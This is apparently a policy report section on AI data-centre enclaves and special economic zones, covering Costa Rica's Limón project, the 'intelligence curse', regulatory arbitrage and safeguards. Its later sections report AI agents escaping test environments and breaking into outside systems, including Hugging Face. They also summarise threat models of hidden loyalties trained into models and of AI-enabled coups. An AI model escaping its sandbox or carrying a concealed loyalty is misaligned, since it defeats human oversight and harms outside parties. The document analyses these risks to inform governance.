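Quantum AI Free Zone Campus is a proposed data centre of up to 200 megawatts in Limón, on Costa Rica's Caribbean coast. The trade ministry withdrew the developer's free-zone status in 2026, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica atrae el interés de grandes centros de datos*, published in December. This looks like a host state using its power before an investor has built anything.

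The dates suggest that officials were routinely enforcing the free-zone scheme's conditions, and there is no sign that they were bargaining over AI. The developer, Quantum Development Inc., had held free-zone status since December 2018, according to La Nación's *Proyecto de desarrollar un ‘data center’ en Limón*. It lost the status in May 2026, about four months before Limón's mayor publicised the AI campus, according to La Nación's *Empresa impulsora de ‘data center’ de IA en Limón perdió régimen*. The company was still advertising the tax benefits in September. The ministry gave two reasons for its decision, the first being that the company had not started operations, according to La Nación's *Comex explica por qué retiró el régimen de zona franca a empresa*.

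The case still shows how a host can keep its power without breaking a promise. Costa Rica's free-zone rules set minimum levels of investment and employment (Procomer, *Guia Regimen Zona Franca*, 2025). A company that accepts such terms can't reasonably complain about losing its tax break if it builds nothing. The government could also withdraw the tax break easily, since it had no plant to close and no workers to lay off. But it took more than seven years to do so, and a shorter deadline would have ended the privilege sooner.

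If the project goes ahead, Costa Rica will also have to settle questions about water and land. The developer says the project would need 350 litres of water a second (Soto Morales 2026, *¿Data center de IA en Limón?*). That is about 30 million litres a day, enough for 150,000 people using 200 litres each. A fifth of households in the district lack drinking water. The land includes wetlands and forest, according to La Nación's *‘Data center’ de IA en Limón se construiría sobre terreno con humedales*.

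Jaime Figueres, who heads a Costa Rican foundation for responsible AI, wants public bodies to agree on their negotiating criteria before companies arrive. *Proyecto de data center en Limón carece de regulación, advierte experto* (León, 2026) reports his view that developers should help supply the extra electricity they need. Setting terms in advance also helps investors, who can then include the cost in their plans. If a government adds the same conditions after construction, they look like the opportunism that investors fear.

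The campus may never be built. The columnist Ulibarri (2026) calls it a mirage in *El gran ‘data center’ en Limón* and worries that officials are giving a poor province false hope. A host should find out whether a developer has money and customers before it puts much effort into negotiating terms.

### The intelligence curse

A host that taxed an AI campus at 42 percent would gain as much as it would from the factory zone, but most of the gain would go to the government instead of workers. In the factory zone, workers receive 73 percent of the host's gain directly and the government receives 9 percent. With the AI campus, workers would receive 5 percent and the government 76 percent, so ordinary people would depend on officials to pass the money on.

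Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that officials might have little reason to do so. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed. A government funded by taxes on workers and businesses needs them to be productive, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools, hospitals and roads. Workers can also strike or leave. A government funded by oil can pay its soldiers and officials while neglecting everyone else. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect if it replaces most human labour. Governments and companies would get their income from AI, so they would need people less, and people would have less power to demand a share of it.

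*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a similar break between elites and workers, in which elites lose their incentive to support public education or a basic income. Special jurisdictions could contribute to this. In Carvalho's scenario, governments desperate for growth create a separate legal and regulatory sphere for AI companies, and those companies then absorb much of the rest of the economy. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

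Well-run resource states are the best objection. Norway has excellent schools and hospitals, and saves much of its oil income in a public fund worth roughly $2 trillion. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966 and spent much of its diamond income on roads and education. Politicians in both countries need votes even when they don't need much tax from voters. A badly governed country may also depend on oil because its other industries have failed, so researchers disagree about how far oil causes bad government.

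Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, which makes its example less reassuring. A host without those institutions couldn't count on acquiring them after the money arrived. Resource states still need people to staff their armies, police and ministries, and advanced AI might remove that dependence too. That would require AI and robots that could do nearly all of the work and that officials could trust to obey them, which is far more than a data centre alone would provide.

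The size of the enclave also matters. In a host state with a $100 billion economy and $20 billion in annual government revenue, the AI campus would provide a quarter of a percent of that revenue at the low tax rate and about 2 percent at the high one. AI enclaves taxed at 42 percent would need to produce almost $24 billion of value added to provide half of the government's revenue. The intelligence curse is therefore a danger for a host with a very successful enclave or a very small economy. Most countries now competing for data centres are more likely to get too little money from them than enough to create this danger.

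### Taxes, dividends and shares

A government can reduce its control over revenue by paying some of it directly to citizens. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face angry voters. An enclave's host could do the same with a fixed share of AI taxes. This would give every citizen a reason to watch what the enclave earned, though a government that didn't fear voters could still stop the payments.

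The host could also ask for benefits other than tax revenue. An opinion piece, Basis Point Insight's *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers*, suggests that governments supporting data centres could receive a share of excess profits, an equity-like stake, or access to computing power. Computing power would be useful mainly to countries with universities and companies ready to use it.

Unlike taxes and free computing, shares keep paying if the company moves its next generation of chips abroad. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes using shares on a much larger scale, with one or more companies developing AGI and shareholders from all over the world. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy shares, up to perhaps 20 percent per country. Some shares could carry fewer votes than others, so that a country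 could receive profits without gaining as much control.

Bostrom is also trying to solve a commitment problem. The US government would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. The government could break these promises, so he wants powerful people in many countries to own shares, which would give them a personal reason to defend the promises. Kennecott's allies gave it similar protection in Chile.

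He would also spread some of the company's data centres among several countries, as far as security allowed. If the United States broke its promises, those countries could seize the equipment as a last resort. The obsolescing bargain would then work in the shareholders' favour, because the threat of seizure would help enforce the deal. But the threat would be weak if the chips were old, and a host might seize them for reasons of its own.

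For people outside the United States, the proposal compares well with an American government project, which would give no ownership to the roughly 96 percent of the world's population who are not American. The advantage is smaller for people in poor countries, who Bostrom concedes would have very little influence per person. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

Buying enough shares to replace the $370 million in wages that the AI campus doesn't pay would cost a host about $12.3 billion, if the shares paid 3 percent a year. A poor country could more realistically ask for shares in return for land, electricity and quick permits, before granting them. But a government that owned part of the company would lose money whenever it regulated the company strictly.

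## Governance risks and possible safeguards

A host government that relies on an enclave for tax, rent or dividends has a reason to regulate it lightly. When the enclave is a port or a clothing factory, lax rules mostly hurt its workers and neighbours. Lax rules on advanced AI could also hurt people in countries that had no part in the deal between the host and the enclave.

### A frontier developer moves to a permissive zone

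Suppose an American company trains some of the world's most capable models and has annual sales of $30 billion. A charter city abroad offers it land, electricity and a promise not to regulate AI. The company moves its training there but keeps its headquarters in San Francisco. It would still face rules that depend on who it is, where its customers are or where its chips come from.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) depends on the companies that signed it on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor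 by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

If the company in the example had signed the White House safety accord, its promises would presumably still apply in the zone, but nobody could make it keep them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. A new company founded in the zone would not have made any of these promises.

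Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the seller is based. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. Lawmakers added this second rule partly to stop companies from sending European data abroad for processing and bringing back only the results, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The rule could reach much further, since a single AI-generated post shared on European social media might be enough to trigger it.

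The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules on model developers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of annual sales, or $900 million in this example. If a fifth of the company's sales were in Europe, leaving would cost it $6 billion a year in sales, so it would probably comply.

The Act's weak point is its exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Act's reach (Constantin,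 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but it is unclear whether that phrase includes a test that reaches the real world by accident.

If the lawyers are right, the company could train a dangerous model in the zone and use it only for its own research there, with little legal risk under the Act.

American export rules depend on where chips go and who will use them. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. A company operating in a Malaysian zone could therefore get chips without a licence if it kept its headquarters in the United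 States, which gives it a reason to stay within reach of American courts.

The rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of higher-risk countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Honduras doesn't seem to be in any of them, so a company might be able to install the same chips at Próspera without a licence, unless it planned to supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies. The rule is meant to keep American computing away from China, so a company could meet every condition and still train an unsafe model.

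Other protections would lapse because they depend on territory. California's inspectors couldn't enter the site, and its labour law might not protect an employee there who reported a danger. Victims of an accident could still sue in California while the company had money there. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face attack in which lawyers argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI. But if the company moved its assets too, victims might win their case and be unable to collect damages.

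American developers currently have few safety rules to escape. The accord created no legal requirements, and Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI. A company would be unlikely to give up good engineers and reliable electricity to avoid such light obligations. An exempt zone would become more attractive if the United States began to license the training of powerful models.

One way to narrow the gap is to regulate companies instead of individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that models change too quickly to be a good basis for rules, whereas regulating the company could cover its research practices and the models it uses internally. Under the proposed scheme, companies volunteer for oversight by government-authorised private bodies and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their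 models. That protection is worth little to a company that nobody can effectively sue, so a developer with all its assets in a zone might not volunteer.

### Flags of convenience and competition in lax rules

Even a zone that attracts no developers could weaken rules elsewhere, because other governments might relax theirs to avoid losing investment. Countries have competed this way for ship registrations for a century. Shipowners can use a "flag of convenience", registering a vessel in a country it has no other connection to. American owners began moving ships to Panama's registry in the 1920s, partly to avoid Prohibition and American labour law. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, and an American company runs Liberia's registry from Virginia.

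Owners saved on taxes and wages, but for decades many ships under these flags were less safe. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. They later began publishing each flag's record. Ships from badly rated registries face more inspections, which delay the ships and cost their owners money, so registries have a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now have good safety records.

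Ship registries still compete, and since 2022 tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to smaller ones such as Gabon's. Private inspection has also sometimes failed. Many flag states leave safety checks to classification societies, which shipowners pay. An Italian society had certified the Erika, a rusting tanker that sank off Brittany in 1999, and French courts later convicted both the society and the oil company Total. AI companies will likewise hire their own auditors under the White House accord. Ball wants several private regulators to compete, with the government overseeing them to prevent a race to the bottom.

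Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to meet European standards to reach European customers. This gives the EU little leverage over a model that never leaves the zone, since a company could use a powerful model internally for months without selling access to anyone.

There is less evidence on AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a contest in which each team can trade safety for speed. A disaster often becomes more likely when there are more teams or when teams know how close their rivals are. A zone that let one team cut safety further could put pressure on all the others. But this is a mathematical model of developers, and it doesn't measure what governments do. Carvalho thinks the United States will waive rules on land, energy and data because its companies would otherwise fall behind China or build in undemocratic countries.

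Governments have so far competed for AI mostly with permits, electricity and tax breaks. Dubai's financial centre even adopted its own AI rules, probably because banks don't want to be based somewhere with a bad reputation. A company that trains models for its own use has less reason to care about the reputation of its location.

### Residents who can't leave and neighbours who never joined

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, or they can stay and try to change it by complaining, protesting or voting. Charter cities and network states rely mainly on people's ability to leave. Hirschman warned that leaving can weaken protest, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. He had seen this in Nigeria, where dissatisfied railway customers switched to trucks and the railways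 stayed bad because the state covered their losses.

An AI enclave might respond poorly when residents leave. If a zone gets all its income from residents and a fifth of them move out, it loses 20 percent of its income. If it gets 95 percent from data centres, it loses only 1 percent. Residents can put pressure on a government by threatening to leave only if it needs them, and the main worry behind the intelligence curse is that governments will stop needing their people.

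Leaving is also easier for some residents than for others. An engineer on a foreign salary can fly home, but a cleaner in debt to a recruiter may have to stay. If the zone's government gets worse, homeowners lose money even if they leave, because buyers will offer less for their houses. Scam compounds are the extreme case, since their guards stop people from leaving at all.

Supporters can reply that many people already have little political say where they live. For someone from a dictatorship, moving to a well-run zone without elections might be an improvement. That is a good argument for letting people move there, but it doesn't justify denying them a vote after they have lived there for 20 years.

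A zone's neighbours are in a weaker position than its residents because they can't withdraw from it. The villagers next to Próspera have no contract to cancel and no votes on its council, so they depend on the Honduran government to protect them. Other governments may hesitate to side with neighbours after seeing the size of the claim Honduras faces for repealing its zone law.

### Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

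Seizing or keeping power illegally usually requires many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could use systems built to obey instead of people who might refuse an order.

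"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI be loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the government later adopts, and those models might pass it on to the systems they help build. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

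An enclave could make a secret project easier to hide. It might have fewer auditors, journalists and rival officials than a capital city, and employees whose visas depend on the company would risk losing them by speaking out. But AI may not matter much for running the enclave itself, because that takes so few people. Gangs in Southeast Asia, for example, hold thousands of workers with ordinary guards.

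An enclave's private owner would probably be too weak to threaten a large country, which could cut off the enclave's chips and electricity or send troops. A small host country is more vulnerable. In 1978 the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew the government of the Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean, with about 50 men. A company with armed drones, strong hacking tools and control over much of the government's income might be able to do the same.

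An enclave's weakness offers no protection if the host's ruler controls it, as in Abu Dhabi, because he already commands an army. AI could make him less dependent on its soldiers. American companies could withdraw their models if he misused them, but he could still run openly available ones.

Carvalho is more concerned with economic power. In his scenario, government backing lets AI companies borrow cheaply and buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and other businesses. They can also raise prices once customers depend on AI. Suppose an accounting firm pays $2 million a year for AI and saves $10 million in wages by dismissing staff. Once the firm has reorganised its work and can't easily rehire them, the AI company could raise the price to nearly $10 million. If the leading companies acted together, they could withhold AI from a whole country, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

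Customers would be much safer if they could switch to a cheap model. Carvalho thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek made this more likely by releasing its R1 model in January 2025, though he expects companies selling AI applications could still become very powerful.

His scenario doesn't require a new city, because the exempt sector he describes is a set of legal privileges for companies mainly in the United States and China. A small enclave would add little to that sector directly, but exemptions can spread from a zone to the rest of a country, as they did from Shenzhen. Romer saw copying as the main benefit of charter cities, but a government could also copy rules that mostly help the companies that lobbied for them.

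### Which failures stay inside a zone

Supporters see a zone's small size as a safety feature. A flaw in a medical AI that seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year would harm about 1,000 people in a country with ten million users, but about one in a zone with 10,000. If the zone tries the system first and finds the flaw, the rest of the country avoids that harm.

The zone might not find it, though. The chance that nobody there is harmed in the first year is

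(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

The trial would then look like a complete success. Small trials are good at revealing common failures, but a government should be careful about treating a successful one as proof that a system is safe for millions of people.

The case for testing new technology in enclaves is strongest when harms are local, visible and easy to stop. If a driverless taxi keeps hitting kerbs in Shenzhen, officials can take the fleet off the road. They can also withdraw delivery robots or software that issues building permits. The case is weaker for medical treatments at Próspera, because patients fly home afterwards. If a side effect appears six months later, the doctors who see it may not know about the trial.

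The case for using zones as test beds fails for harms that spread through networks or copying. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outsiders' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, according to Mascellino. Meta had also disclosed an incident. These tests already had technical barriers, and a zone's border would have added nothing. Nor would it help against stolen models, AI-designed pathogens or attempts to seize power. A useful test bed for these dangers is a well-sealed computer system monitored by competent people, and a zone that attracts developers by promising not to interfere is unlikely to provide one.

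Governments can also run supervised trials without a separate territory. The EU AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test systems under a regulator's guidance.

### Safeguards

Several of the cases already have partial safeguards, though mostly for purposes other than AI safety.

| Safeguard | Where something like it exists | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Dubai's financial centre, for data protection; the Golden Triangle zone, by Lao police; Abu Dhabi, under agreements with the United States | Little sign of routine checks on how powerful models behave |
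| Incident reporting | The EU AI Act, for the most powerful models sold in Europe | No zone seems to have its own public system for AI incidents |
| Conditions on chips and power | American chip rules; Thailand's power cuts to compounds in Myanmar | Aimed at China and at crime |
| Outside courts | Arbitration for Próspera's investors; ordinary courts for computing zones in rich countries | Próspera's neighbours can't use the arbitration |
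| Expiry dates | Costa Rica's free zones, where companies can lose their status if they don't start operating | Guarantees and leases elsewhere last 50 or 99 years |
| Residents' votes | British and American computing zones; Próspera, in part | None in Dubai's zones or in the draft Freedom Cities Act |

**Inspections** have to be unannounced to be worth much, but the Golden Triangle zone's managers advertised one in advance. Inspectors of AI projects would also need access to the models and to records of what the models did. Electricity use can reveal that a large training run is under way, but not what the model has learned. Few host governments have experts who could determine that, so they might need to borrow some from another government.

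*US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reports that G42 already runs a "Regulated Technology Environment" in Abu Dhabi under security requirements that the American and Emirati governments agreed on. Both governments regard it as a gold standard, but they also want the campus to succeed. The environment is designed to protect sensitive technology, so passing its checks wouldn't show that a model was safe. A data embassy agreement that keeps the host country's police away from foreign data could also keep safety inspectors away from a foreign model, unless the two governments write in an exception.

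**Incident reports** should go to someone outside the company. Under the White House accord, the internal team and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. According to Constantin, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents after the summer's incidents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A zone's charter could require a company to notify the host within a few days, and to notify any other country whose systems were affected. Companies would worry about lawsuits, so the host might keep the first report confidential.

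**Conditions on chips and power** are easier to enforce than most promises because an AI company needs constant electricity and new chips every few years. Under the November export rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or a lower export status, so a host has reason to police its own zone. The United States could add safety conditions to the same system. But a patron could also use those conditions for unrelated ends, such as winning a trade dispute, so a host would be wise to get the conditions in writing.

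**Outside courts** could protect residents as well as investors. An early plan for the Honduran zones would have allowed appeals to the Supreme Court of Mauritius and then to the Privy Council in London. Judges so far away would have had little reason to favour the developer or the Honduran government. People living near a zone would also need the right to bring cases and help paying for them, since a fishing village can't easily hire lawyers in London.

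**Expiry dates** conflict with investors' desire for stability, but a host doesn't have to make every promise last equally long. It could guarantee property rights and tax rates for decades while letting exemptions from AI rules lapse after five years unless its legislature renews them. Data centre operators replace most of their equipment about that often, so they would know the new rules before buying the next generation of chips. AI can change a lot in five years, so the host would also need the power to suspend an exemption in an emergency.

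Voting rights would give long-term residents a way to object without leaving, but they protect people less when one employer dominates, as SpaceX does at Starbase. They also do not help people who live just outside the boundary. Honduras could have held a referendum that included the villages around Próspera before it approved the zone.
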